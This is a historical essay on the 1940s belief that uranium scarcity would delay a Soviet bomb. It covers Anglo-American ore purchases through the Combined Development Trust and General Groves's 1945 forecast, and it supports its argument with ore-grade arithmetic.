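# The belief that scarce uranium would prolong the US atomic monopoly, and how it failed

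## Uranium ore and what a first atomic bomb required

Late in the Second World War and in the first years after it, American officials hoped that a shortage of uranium would prolong the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. No one could build a bomb without uranium, and geologists knew of only a few places with rich ore. From 1944 the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's supply. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme to build the bomb), was among those who expected poor Soviet ore to delay a Soviet bomb for many years. Both the purchases and the forecast rested on the scarcity premise, the belief that usable ore was so rare, and so little of it within Soviet reach, that the shortage would long delay a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Governments that now restrict the sale of advanced computer chips,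 hoping to slow a rival's work on artificial intelligence, rely on a similar argument about a scarce input.

Whether the premise was reasonable depends on how much uranium a first bomb requires and how much ore a country must mine to get it.

### Two routes from uranium to a bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus. Each fission releases more neutrons, and if on average more than one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction multiplies. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, lists four things that can happen to a neutron: it can escape from the uranium, be absorbed by uranium without causing fission, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause a fission. A chain reaction continues only if fission produces enough neutrons to make up for all the losses.

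A lump of natural uranium will not explode, however large it is, because about 99.3% of it is uranium-238, an isotope (a variant of the element with its own atomic weight) that absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits readily. A bomb requires either uranium with most of the uranium-238 removed or plutonium, an artificial element that works about as well as pure uranium-235.

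Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. It is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically identical and differ very little in weight, and in 1940 hydrogen was the only element whose isotopes had been separated on a large scale. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the weapon, reports that the plants there had reached 80 to 89% uranium-235 by the spring of 1945. At a ratio of one to 140, each kilogram of uranium-235 requires at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium. Real plants need more because they leave some of the isotope behind. The first Soviet gaseous diffusion plant, which enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous membranes, used 175 to 220 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of 90% material. In 1940 physicists commonly guessed that a bomb would need between one and 100 kilograms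 of uranium-235. The upper guess implies at least 14 tonnes of natural uranium.

Engineers make plutonium from uranium-238. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can dissolve the uranium and extract the plutonium without separating isotopes. The neutrons come from a steady, controlled chain reaction in a reactor. Natural uranium can sustain this reaction if engineers embed lumps of it in a moderator, a light material such as graphite that slows neutrons to the speeds at which uranium-235 splits most easily. Both the uranium and the graphite must be extremely pure, with many impurities limited to a few parts per million.

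A reactor also has to be big. Neutrons cause fissions throughout the uranium but escape through its surface, and as a pile of uranium grows, its volume increases faster than its surface. Below the critical size, too many neutrons escape for the chain reaction to continue. The builders of a plutonium reactor therefore have to collect nearly the whole load of uranium before they can make any useful amount of plutonium.

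Groves chose to pursue uranium enrichment and plutonium production at the same time. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) describes enrichment as the better understood route, since the physics was fairly settled and the main difficulty was production. Plutonium was a gamble, as by 1942 chemists in Chicago had purified only about two millionths of a gram of its oxide. Both routes worked, supplying enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Soviet physicists had less choice about where to begin. Emelyanov, a Soviet official who later sat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, recalled that in the early stage they could count only on natural uranium, and so built their first reactor around graphite.

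### The uranium in the first reactors

Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago started the world's first reactor on 2 December 1942. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report, puts the reactor's uranium metal at about 6 short tons (5.4 metric tons). That was all the metal the group could get, and uranium oxide made up the rest of the fuel. The reactor first ran at half a watt, which proved that a chain reaction could sustain itself but made no useful quantity of plutonium.

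A production reactor, which makes plutonium for weapons, is much larger. The first, the B Reactor at Hanford in Washington State, had 1,200 tons of graphite crossed by 2,004 aluminium tubes. The tubes held uranium slugs, and river water pumped through them carried off the heat. According to the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020), workers began loading fuel on 13 September 1944, the reactor started up 13 days later, and the first plutonium left for the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in February 1945.

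The Soviet counterpart, Reactor A in the Urals, had 1,149 channels and started up on 10 June 1948. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) gives its load as 120 to 130 tonnes of natural uranium. The operators left the fuel in for about 100 days, let it cool for another 30 to 40, and then sent it for chemical treatment. Each tonne yielded about 0.1 kilograms of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb held roughly 6 kilograms, so a bomb of that design required passing some 60 tonnes of uranium through the reactor, about half of one load.

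*The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021), a Japanese review of Soviet documents and memoirs, estimates that the Soviet Union needed 200 tonnes of uranium metal in total in 1946 and 1947. Of that, 150 tonnes were for Reactor A and its predecessor F-1, a small experimental reactor in Moscow. A country that could obtain roughly 150 to 200 tonnes of uranium, and had the industry to purify it, therefore had the material for a first plutonium bomb.

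Building an arsenal takes more uranium than building a first bomb, because the reactors need new fuel for each load. Diakov estimates that by the early 1950s Reactor A alone was discharging about 340 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 58 kilograms of plutonium. A shortage of ore could therefore limit how many bombs a country built long after it had stopped affecting when the country built its first.

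In 1942 the Americans were short of uranium metal, not ore. According to the Smyth Report, a survey that November found that suppliers could deliver enough ore at once. But at the end of 1941 the country had only a few grams of good uranium metal, and the shortage seriously delayed the Chicago work for most of the following year. Westinghouse had been making the metal at about $1,000 a pound; by November 1942 it had brought the cost down to $22. Ore is one of several things that can set the date of a first bomb, so a forecast based on ore alone assumes that everything else will be ready sooner.

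### From rock to metal

Ore grade is the share of uranium in the rock by weight. At a grade of 0.1%, a tonne of ore holds one kilogram of uranium. Some of that stays behind in the waste after crushing and chemical treatment, and the share that the plant does extract is the recovery. The arithmetic is short:

metal obtained = ore mined × grade × recovery

Suppose a country wants 100 tonnes of uranium metal and can choose between two mines. One has very rich ore that is easy to treat. The other has ore so poor that the plant loses half the uranium in it.

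| | Very rich ore | Very poor ore |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | 25% | 0.1% |
| Recovery | 80% | 50% |
| Metal from one tonne of ore | 200 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Ore needed for 100 tonnes of metal | 500 tonnes | 200,000 tonnes |

The poor mine has to move 400 times as much rock. If a miner brings up half a tonne a day, the rich ore takes 1,000 working days of labour and the poor ore 400,000. About 670 miners, working 300 days a year, would finish the larger job in two years. The mill would need hundreds of times more crushing capacity and much more acid or other chemicals, and the metal would cost far more. But gold and copper miners of the 1940s routinely handled much larger tonnages, and a government that wants a bomb badly enough can produce uranium at a loss.

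Because the three terms multiply, an increase in one can offset a shortfall in another. Better chemistry that raised recovery at the poor mine from 50 to 75% would cut the rock needed from 200,000 tonnes to about 133,000. More miners could also make up for low recovery by digging more rock. Soviet ore in the 1940s was close to that of the poor mine, and according to Ichikawa, Soviet plants recovered on average only 56% of the uranium in it.

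Labour and chemistry cannot make up for a lack of uranium in the ground. The 200,000 tonnes of poor ore in the example must exist within reach, and someone must have found them. Poor Soviet ore was therefore not enough to make the scarcity premise true. The ore also had to contain very little uranium in total, or the Soviet government had to be unwilling to pay to extract it.

Uranium totals are easy to misread because producers usually count uranium as oxide, U3O8, which is about 85% uranium by weight. Thus 100 tonnes of metal corresponds to about 118 tonnes of oxide. An ore's grade likewise looks somewhat higher when given in oxide than in metal.

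The other convention concerns reserves, the ore that geologists know or infer to be in the ground and judge worth mining at a given cost, so reserves depend on price as well as geology. Adamson (2017), in *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco*, notes that by the early 1950s prospectors were using 0.1% as the minimum grade for viable reserves. The huge phosphate beds at Khouribga in Morocco had grades of only 0.03 to 0.05%. A correct estimate of reserves could therefore leave them out, even though a million tonnes of rock at 0.04% contains 400 tonnes of uranium, twice what the Soviet programme needed for 1946 and 1947.

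### Why uranium looked rare

Before the war there was little reason to look for uranium. Mining companies wanted radium, which doctors valued for treating tumours and skin disease and which occurs in minute amounts in uranium ore. The uranium itself went into pottery glazes and coloured glass. Belgian and Canadian producers dominated this small market, and in 1939 they agreed to share it 60 to 40. Two rich mines were enough for the few buyers, and a prospector who found a third would have struggled to sell its output.

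The largest available sources in 1942 were the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo and the Eldorado mine on Great Bear Lake in northern Canada, according to the Utah Geological Survey. The Congo mine would become the main object of Anglo-American purchases. Geologists also counted Jáchymov (Joachimsthal in German), in the Bohemian part of Czechoslovakia, as a rich deposit. The United States had its own ore on the Colorado Plateau, chiefly carnotite, which contains uranium and vanadium, but it was much poorer than the Congolese ore. Geologists also knew of lesser deposits in Madagascar, India and Russian Turkestan (Soviet Central Asia), and of small occurrences around the world.

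A list like this records where people had looked. The US Geological Survey made much the same point in an interim report on its uranium work. Knowledge of a country's minerals usually builds up over many years, but uranium had jumped from "subsidiary economic interest" to great strategic importance, and the survey had to gather the facts in a hurry. Lack of demand had held back the search for uranium even more in the Soviet Union. *Physics Today*'s *Soviet uranium boosters* describes a small group of scientists who needed radioactive minerals for their research but couldn't find them without doing more research. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the country had no significant industry for extracting uranium and had located no promising deposits, although its geologists knew of some small ones in Central Asia.

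Uranium is not especially rare. The Smyth Report gives its average abundance in the earth's crust as about 4 parts per million, or 4 grams in a tonne of ordinary rock. Ore at 0.1% is 250 times richer than that, and the 25% ore in the example is more than 60,000 times richer. When geologists of the 1940s called uranium scarce, they meant that deposits anywhere near as rich as those in the Congo or at Great Bear Lake were rare. Soviet prospects depended on how common ore of around 0.1% was, and hardly anyone had yet had reason to find out.

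*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American government's 1946 study of how to bring atomic energy under international control, shows how one idea of scarcity turned into the other. It started from the correct premise that uranium is the only substance reasonably abundant in nature that can sustain a chain reaction by itself. It accepted that uranium is spread fairly widely over the world and that prospectors would find many new sources. It then reported, qualifying the statement with "apparently", the authorities' view that high concentrations occur "only under very special geologic conditions", and inferred that inspectors would have to watch relatively limited areas. The inference holds only if a bomb-maker needs high concentrations. A bomb-maker willing to mine the 0.1% ore of the example does not need them, so inspectors would have to watch much larger areas.

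Few people in Washington drew that distinction at the time. According to a history by the Idaho National Laboratory, the assumption that uranium was scarce continued to influence how governments and scientists treated it during the war and just afterwards, and even affected the design of early American reactors. In Adamson's account, American geologists were convinced that deposits worth exploiting were rare enough to justify trying to control every one of them.

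## The Combined Development Trust's attempt to buy up the world's ore

Groves wanted to control every deposit worth working, but no list of them existed, so he set up a secret worldwide survey code-named the Murray Hill Area Project. Its staff read tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). Groves also sent geologists abroad. A contractor, the Union Mines Development Corporation, did the geological work on the Colorado Plateau.

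A survey of documents could find only ore that somebody had already described, and much of the Soviet Union was still unprospected. Groves could therefore be far more confident about which mines to buy than about what a rival might find on its own territory.

### One trust with two aims

Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust by an agreement of 13 June 1944. The Dutch historians Wiebes and Zeeman, in *Nederland en het Manhattan-project*, describe Groves as the driving force behind it. The Trust's job was to buy raw materials for atomic weapons outside American and British jurisdiction. Groves chaired it, and it reported to the Combined Policy Committee, made up of American, British and Canadian officials. The United States and the British side split the cost equally. Buying jointly meant that the two allies would not bid against each other for the same ore.

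The Trust also sought thorium, a metal that absorbs neutrons and turns into uranium-233, which splits as readily as uranium-235. No one had made a bomb from uranium-233, but in 1944 the scientists thought it could probably be done.

Groves wanted ore both to supply the Manhattan Project and to deny ore to everyone else, above all the Soviet Union. One purchase could serve both purposes, but supply required only that enough ore reach the American plants, while denial failed if a rival obtained even a modest amount. In December 1945 Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, took 100 tons of uranium and thorium as the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project. By that measure, denial meant keeping a rival below 100 tons, whatever share of the world's ore the Trust held.

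According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Groves told the committee that month that the Trust was trying to secure exclusive control of all deposits and supplies, wherever they might be. Because several members were new, he asked the committee to restate this denial policy. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, saw no alternative to it, at least until the powers could reach some wider arrangement, and the others agreed.

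The Manhattan Project transferred tens of millions of dollars to Groves's personal bank account, and he used the money to fund the Murray Hill survey and the Trust's purchases. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives two motives, secrecy and avoiding congressional oversight. Congress votes money for a stated purpose and auditors check how officials spend it, so with ordinary funding, anyone who followed the accounts would have seen the United States paying to reopen a uranium mine in Africa. The arrangement also meant that hardly anyone outside Groves's circle could ask whether a particular purchase was worth making, a question that later arose over the thorium agreements.

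Stalin knew from espionage something of what Murray Hill and the Trust were doing, including things Congress had not learned. Donald Maclean, First Secretary at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, was a Soviet agent.

### The Belgian agreement

The British and Americans turned first to the Congo. Until 1944 the Manhattan Project had bought Congolese ore by ordinary commercial contract from Edgar Sengier, the director of Union Minière du Haut Katanga, which owned the Shinkolobwe mine. The Belgian government, in exile in London, knew nothing of these deals. But only a government could forbid everyone in its territory to sell ore to a third party, so in March 1944 the British and Americans approached the Belgian ministers for the first time. The Belgians were willing to sign but wanted Sengier's expertise in the talks, and he travelled from Washington to London. According to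 Wiebes and Zeeman, the Americans were content to let him go because they expected his presence to bring a quick agreement.

Paul-Henri Spaak (1944) set out the terms of an agreement on 26 September 1944 in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*. John Winant accepted them the same day in *The American Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Belgian Minister*. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of atomic matters in London, sent Spaak an identical letter for Britain. The three governments classed the resulting agreement as a military secret.

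The main commercial part of the agreement was a contract under which the African Metals Corporation, acting for Union Minière, would deliver to the Trust ore and concentrates containing about 3,440,000 pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. That amount of oxide contains about 1,320 tonnes of uranium metal, roughly seven to nine times what a country needed for a first plutonium bomb. The Belgian government undertook to ensure that the company delivered the ore, and the American and British governments that the Trust accepted it. Spaak's memorandum left the price to the contract, and the two buying governments guaranteed it. Because the Shinkolobwe mine had shut down, they also promised to help the company obtain the materials it needed to reopen and develop it.

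A separate clause let the United States and Britain keep the ore from other buyers. Belgium gave them first refusal on all uranium and thorium ore from the Congo for as long as the contract ran and for ten years after that. This did not oblige them to buy any ore, but the owner could not sell it to anyone else without offering it to them first. They could thus keep Congolese ore off the market for more than a decade while paying only for what they wanted.

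Belgium gave up much of its control over the ore in return for a guaranteed sale. It could keep reasonable quantities for research and industry, but could not use any as a source of energy without the agreement of both partners. If the partners decided to produce commercial power from Congolese ore, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms", a phrase that Spaak did not define. The memorandum justified the arrangement as a measure "for the protection of civilization". The memorandum caused an uproar in Belgium in the summer of 1947, when the government of the day refused to publish it.

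By the end of 1945 the Trust had signed two further contracts with African Metals, and the company had driven a harder bargain. It insisted on a gold clause, which ties payment to the price of gold to protect the seller if the currency falls. American law barred the US negotiators from accepting one, so the parties settled on a gold clause for Britain's share of the cost and a 15% premium on the American share. Because the two governments might then pay different sums for the same ore, their representatives exchanged letters recording that their obligations were equal.

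Groves wanted the ore out of the Congo before the option ran out. He told the committee that the Trust's policy was to extract high-grade ore and bring it under control as early as possible, and that he hoped the Congo deposits would be worked out in ten years. This served both aims, since ore in an American warehouse would be beyond the reach of whoever governed the Congo in 1960 or later, Belgian or otherwise. Groves also reported a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium, which gave him reason to hurry, because once a state owned its ore, the Trust could no longer secure it through a deal with a mining company.

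### What the buying brought in

By January 1947 the Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the bomb project, had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide.

| Source | Share | Oxide, tonnes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 68.3% | 6,200 |
| Colorado Plateau | 13.2% | 1,200 |
| Canada | 11.1% | 1,000 |
| Elsewhere | 7.4% | 700 |

The total contains about 7,700 tonnes of uranium metal. A weapons programme needs 150 to 200 tonnes to make its first plutonium bomb, so the Americans had secured enough for roughly forty to fifty programmes to reach that point. As a way of securing supply, the effort clearly succeeded.

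The Trust's share of that success is less clear. The contract of September 1944 covered 1,560 tonnes, only a quarter of the Congolese oxide. The rest must have arrived under other contracts, including those that the Manhattan Project had made with Sengier before the Trust existed. The oxide from the Colorado Plateau did not depend on foreign purchases, since most of it came from tailings that vanadium mills had already discarded as waste. An ordinary buyer with plenty of money could have obtained much of this uranium without trying to corner the world's ore.

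The Trust's particular contribution was to give the United States and Britain exclusive access to ore. With an option on the Congo's uranium and access to the Eldorado mine in Canada, the two countries controlled almost 90% of the known supplies, according to Wiebes and Zeeman. At the end of 1945, Groves put their share at 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium.

### The quarrel over dividing the ore

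Britain had paid its half but received no ore during the war. On 4 July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee decided that everything the Trust acquired for the two countries should go to the United States for weapons "against the common enemy". The British members pointed out that this left their country without a reserve. The committee noted the complaint and agreed that the Trust should hold any ore beyond what the wartime weapons required.

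Japan's surrender six weeks later removed the reason for the rule. Britain also now had a use for uranium. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, told the committee in 1945 that his government would set up a research establishment to deal with all aspects of atomic energy. In November of that year the American, British and Canadian leaders agreed that the committee and the Trust should continue "in a suitable form", and left the committee to decide what that form should be. According to a later State Department account, the committee worked over several meetings to draft a successor to the Quebec Agreement, the wartime pact between Roosevelt and Churchill on atomic cooperation.

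In early 1946, in the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, the British proposed to split the Trust's ore equally, with half for the United States and half for Britain and Canada together. The split would cover deliveries for the rest of 1946 and everything that had arrived since V-J Day, the day of Japan's surrender. They argued that the ore should be divided this way because the partners had shared the cost equally.

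The main text of the same memorandum proposed a different principle that suited Britain less well. The committee would allocate ore "to meet the requirements of the three Governments", as it judged them. The United States had production reactors that consumed large amounts of uranium, while Britain had only plans for a laboratory. Allocating by current need would have sent nearly all the ore to America, whereas allocating by payment would have sent half. The equal split appeared only in an annex, as a draft proposal. The British also warned that as all three national programmes grew, raw materials "may well become in short supply", and suggested that the committee look for ways to use less.

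The committee took up the paper on 15 April 1946. History Commons describes a British file that follows the dispute through negotiations over quotas and forecasts of the Congo's output to an eventual agreement on dividing the uranium, paying for it and shipping Britain's share home. The two governments had bought the ore together to keep it from the Soviet Union, but their belief that uranium was scarce had begun to cause trouble between them, because each saw the other's share as a loss to itself.

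### Thorium in Brazil, Travancore and the Indies

Most of the world's accessible thorium lay in monazite, a heavy mineral mined from beach sands and tin workings. The main sources were Brazil, the princely state of Travancore in southern India, and the tin islands of the Netherlands East Indies. The Trust approached all three in 1945, because tying up Brazil's thorium would achieve nothing if a rival could buy the same mineral from India or the Indies. On 8 March 1945, with a Brazilian agreement in sight, the Americans and British decided that Britain should come to terms with Travancore as quickly as possible, and that they should find out whether the Indies had enough thorium to justify an agreement with the Dutch. Wiebes and Zeeman report that Groves considered that inquiry irrelevant. He wanted control of all thorium as a matter of principle, however little there was in any one place.

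On 17 February 1945 Edward Stettinius, the American Secretary of State, personally asked President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil for an understanding that Brazil would not sell monazite to others without American consent and would sell it to the United States on reasonable terms. He deliberately named no price or quantity. In *Memorandum by the Commanding General, Manhattan Engineer District (Groves)*, Groves (1945) passed on a report by Major John Vance of his staff, who was in the room. Stettinius told Vargas that the United States wanted the monazite "for industrial purposes". He added that Indian sand, which was richer and cheaper to mine, might soon take over the market, but that the United States preferred to buy within the hemisphere. The cover story was plausible because American firms had bought all of Brazil's monazite exports for the previous five years. Vargas agreed to negotiate,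 provided that his government approved the result.

The United States and Brazil signed an agreement on 10 July 1945. It covered 3,000 tons of monazite, gave the United States an option to extend it, and gave Washington a say over where Brazil's thorium could go. Wiebes and Zeeman put the value of the monazite at a little over £23,000, assuming an average thorium content of 5%.

The arrangement was cheap but did not prove durable. In 1947 the Brazilians said they were ready to discuss further sales, and Washington gave formal notice in the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Brazil* that it would use its option. In April 1948 the Rio embassy cabled that the foreign minister, Raul Fernandes, had a different agreement in mind (Key, 1948). Brazil would keep part of the output, process the sands as far as possible before export, and be free to comply with any plan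 for atomic control that the United Nations adopted. The Brazilian government would also ask its Congress for money to expropriate the existing mining concessions. Brazil was bargaining over industry and income, but Washington cared mainly about who else might receive the sand, and it turned the proposals down in July. Its stated objection, in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Brazil* (1948), was that they would permit shipment outside the Western Hemisphere.

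Britain handled the negotiations in Travancore. It had not reached a final agreement by December 1945, but Groves could report that mining of the monazite sands had stopped and that the British had full control over exports. This denied the sands to other countries, but it soon hurt ordinary industries that used the cerium and other rare earths in monazite. In 1947 the Combined Policy Committee discussed how to resume some shipments. Canada wanted the cerium from 75 tons of monazite a year and three or four tons of thorium oxide. According to the State Department's record, the committee agreed to assure American manufacturers that they would receive some supplies from Travancore as soon as possible.

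By then, as the State Department official Gullion reminded his superiors, Britain held the agreement with India, and the United States held the one with Brazil, from which Britain also benefited. India became independent in August 1947, and Travancore joined it. Britain had once arranged these purchases within its own empire, but they now depended on a sovereign state with its own plans. Washington was still negotiating for Indian monazite in the early 1950s. According to State Department minutes, Secretary of State Dean Acheson then counted on 9,000 tons from South Africa and 7,500 from Brazil over three years, and on 7,500 more from India only if the talks succeeded.

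The agreement with the Netherlands shows most clearly how the Trust worked, because Wiebes and Zeeman later found the Dutch text in an envelope in a foreign ministry safe. Jonathan Helmreich had mentioned the agreement in *Gathering Rare Ores* (1986), a history of the uranium diplomacy, but could not give its terms because he had not found the document.

Anderson raised the matter with the Dutch foreign minister, Eelco van Kleffens, on 12 July 1945, and formal talks began on 30 July. The Dutch delegation included the physicist Hendrik Kramers and Johan van den Broek, head of the Billiton company, which mined tin on the islands where the monazite lay. Van den Broek asked to see the Belgian agreement and asked how far the research on uranium and thorium had gone. The British and Americans refused both requests.

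The first draft of the agreement would have been renewable every three years, for up to 48 years. The buyers would have taken 300 tons of monazite a year, with at least 6% thorium, at £10 a ton. Van den Broek then discovered that his figures were wrong. The company's monazite had never contained more than 3 or 4% thorium oxide, so the buyers could have refused every shipment as too poor. The final version required 200 tons a year with at least 3% thorium, priced in proportion to its thorium content, and could run for no more than 21 years. At best it would have earned the Netherlands about £1,650 a year.

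The quantities hardly mattered, because the agreement's main clause covered all the material the buyers did not take. The Dutch government promised to control all exports of thorium and monazite from its territory and to allow them only to countries Washington and London approved. Van Kleffens thought the agreement favored the Dutch.

He signed on 4 August, two days before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Dutch constitution required the government to submit treaties to parliament and to inform it of other agreements as soon as possible, so the parties avoided any wording that suggested a treaty and did not inform parliament. Only the prime minister and the minister for overseas territories knew. In 1968 van Kleffens told the historian Loe de Jong that this was the only time he had departed from the law, and that he had done so after long thought.

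On 17 August 1945, less than two weeks after the signing, Sukarno and Hatta proclaimed the independence of Indonesia. The Dutch had promised control over minerals in islands they would soon be fighting to keep. No monazite was shipped under the agreement in its first three years. Mining revived slowly, and the buyers had lost interest because thorium offered no advantage over uranium and all the research now concentrated on uranium. When the British asked for a sample in July 1947, an official who knew nothing of the secret sent it to a Dutch physics institute, and it reached the British a year later.

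Washington still renewed the agreement. In April 1948, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador of the Netherlands* extended the term by three years and asked to send three mineral engineers to survey the islands of Billiton, Banka and Singkep. The Americans had bought control of the Indies' thorium three years earlier without knowing how much there was. Neither Britain nor the United States had a use for the monazite, so the renewal makes sense only as a way to stop anyone else from obtaining it without their consent. By then the Trust had spent much of its diplomatic effort on denying rivals a material that nobody was using to make bombs.

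### Sweden

Sweden was a more serious concern because it had uranium. In his December 1945 letter, Groves wrote that Sweden had 40% of the large deposits of lower-grade ore that could soon be developed commercially, and that the rest were in South Africa, within the British Empire. Sweden was also neutral and close to the Soviet Union.

Herschel Johnson, the American minister in Stockholm, went to the Swedish foreign ministry on 27 July 1945 with joint American and British instructions. He asked Sweden to put its uranium-bearing materials under effective control and to commit itself not to export any without American and British consent. Johnson (1945) recounts in *Memorandum by the Minister in Sweden (Johnson)* that the Swedes readily agreed to the first request. Their government could already block exports by refusing licences, and the new foreign minister, Östen Undén, was prepared to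 start at once. Undén would not commit himself on the second request, and remarked when he read the written proposals that they went "a long way".

Johnson replied that Swedish export controls alone would not satisfy Washington, because a later government could relax them. He wrote that the two men "danced warily around the subject of Russia". Undén suggested that the Americans feared Sweden might one day give in to pressure for an export licence. Johnson denied this and said he was worried that the known existence of the ore might tempt someone to apply extreme pressure. The Swedes also thought their scientists might find peaceful uses for the uranium.

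Sweden was still considering the proposals when the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In its final answer, Sweden rejected a secret option that would put its uranium, in words that Wiebes and Zeeman quote, "in the hands exclusively of two of the great Powers of the world". It made some commitments in a note of 11 September 1945 and promised orally to give the Americans information about its own atomic programme.

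Timing and wartime alliances both help explain why Belgium, Brazil and the Netherlands signed and Sweden refused. The first three signed before Hiroshima, when they could not know what they were selling, and Sweden refused afterwards. Anderson was aware of the deadline. On 2 August he told the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that "there is very little time left now" before the weapon became public. The three sellers were also the buyers' allies. The Belgian and Dutch governments had spent the war in London, and Brazil had fought on the same side. Sweden had kept out of the war by staying neutral, and a secret pact with two great powers would have endangered that policy whatever price they offered.

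The Americans considered Swedish uranium again in 1948, when Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett wondered whether they might need it for themselves. In *The Ambassador in Sweden (Matthews) to the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Matthews expected Sweden to keep its promises of 1945 and to refuse the Soviet Union any equipment that the Americans could show was important for a bomb. But he saw no likelihood of its selling uranium to the United States. His staff wrote that Sweden would first have to abandon neutrality, which Matthews took to mean that Washington must either change Swedish foreign policy by drastic means or do without the ore. Sweden was already withholding its uranium from Moscow for its own reasons, which also kept it from supplying Washington.

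### The limits of purchase

Buying worked best at Shinkolobwe, where one company owned the mine, a friendly government ruled the territory, and both wanted to sell. Elsewhere the Trust was asking governments to give up some control over their own minerals, often for very small sums, and each government's answer depended on its politics. A signed agreement lasted only as long as the signatory held the territory and still wanted the bargain, as the Trust soon learned in the Indies and Brazil. At the end of 1945 the Trust was still trying to obtain complete control of the uranium in Portugal, where Groves judged the deposits large enough to let a country carry out extensive experimental work.

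The Trust could not buy ore in places where the Soviet Union could take it. In November 1945 Moscow obtained Czechoslovakia's uranium through a secret treaty that resembled the Belgian one. The Trust also could not buy ore that nobody had found. Groves himself thought new discoveries "not improbable" in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, and he told the committee there was "no possibility" of complete commercial and political control over the world's uranium and thorium.

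He expected cost to protect the monopoly where the Trust did not control the ore, since those deposits were mostly poor and expensive to work. Under Sweden's plans for 1948, a small first plant would treat 3,000 tons a year of kolm, a uranium-bearing coal that occurs in slivers in Swedish shale, and extract about nine tons of uranium. A larger plant, to follow later, would cost 10 million kronor, or about $2.8 million at the exchange rate of the time, and produce 20 to 35 tons a year from the shale itself. At that rate Sweden, a small neutral country interested mainly in electricity, would have passed Groves's minimum of 100 tons in three to five years.

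## The 1945 forecast and those who disputed it

Sweden could expect to pass 100 tons within a few years by working very poor rock, yet Groves still counted on cost to keep rivals out. He explained why in his letter of 3 December 1945 to Patterson, who chaired the Combined Policy Committee. In it he expressed the scarcity premise in percentages and included most of the facts a sceptical reader would have needed to doubt that premise.

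Groves (1945) had stated the premise more simply in April. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* described uranium as "not a widespread element in recoverable amounts" and named three moderately substantial sources: the Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado Plateau. One reason for buying Congolese ore, he explained, was to avoid ending the war with the American continent's deposits practically used up. By December his list also included South Africa, Sweden, India, Argentina and the Soviet Union. Most of the added countries had poor ore, which is probably why he had left them out in April. Even so, the list had grown from three regions to eight in seven months, which made it a poor basis for a long forecast.

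### Three shares of the world's uranium

In the December letter, Groves sorted uranium into three classes by how soon it could be mined and at what cost. For each class he estimated the share held by "the Trust group of nations", meaning the United States, the British Empire and the countries whose ore they had secured by agreement.

| Class of uranium | Trust group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
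| Large lower-grade deposits fit for early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade deposits that might open in ten years or more, if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

The Trust group's share falls at each step from working mines to ore that a determined government could mine regardless of price. Groves put the most reassuring figure first, but it covered only the mines that existed in 1945, and a country starting an atomic programme would open new ones.

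He gave no tonnages for any class, and without them a share of output is a poor guide to a rival's prospects. A rival needed the remaining 3% to exceed his minimum of 100 tons, and a rough calculation suggests that it could. If the 7,700 tonnes of metal in the American stock of January 1947 were 97% of several years' output, the other 3% would be about 240 tonnes, enough for two projects of the minimum size. The American stock is only a crude proxy for world output, since some of it came from old mill waste, but the calculation shows that a near-monopoly of output can leave a rival with enough uranium for a first bomb.

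The minimum was a good estimate, not far below the load of the first Soviet production reactor. Groves did not compare the Soviet Union's likely supply with that minimum.

### The Soviet Union in the letter

Groves saw only two countries outside the Trust's reach, the Soviet Union and possibly Sweden, with the resources and industrial power to challenge it in the near future. He set the Soviet threat aside because Soviet raw materials were "far inferior" to the Trust group's and, in all probability, would not be used "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

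The forecast therefore depended on whether Stalin's government would disregard them. Groves did not discuss this, though his third class of ore covered that case. The Soviet Union and Argentina together held nearly two-thirds of the ore in that class, but he did not say how much each had. He put the development of such ore at least ten years away, without giving a reason. A mining company might well wait ten years for the price to rise before opening a poor deposit, but a government indifferent to price had no reason to wait.

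In his letter, Groves assumed that the Soviet Union would put cost ahead of speed from the start, although he knew from experience that a government that wants a bomb quickly does the opposite. The United States had put speed first during the war and spent about $2 billion doing so. Only after the war did cost become the main constraint. Five days before he signed the letter, Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that his plants at Oak Ridge were now economising because money was "controlling where time was before".

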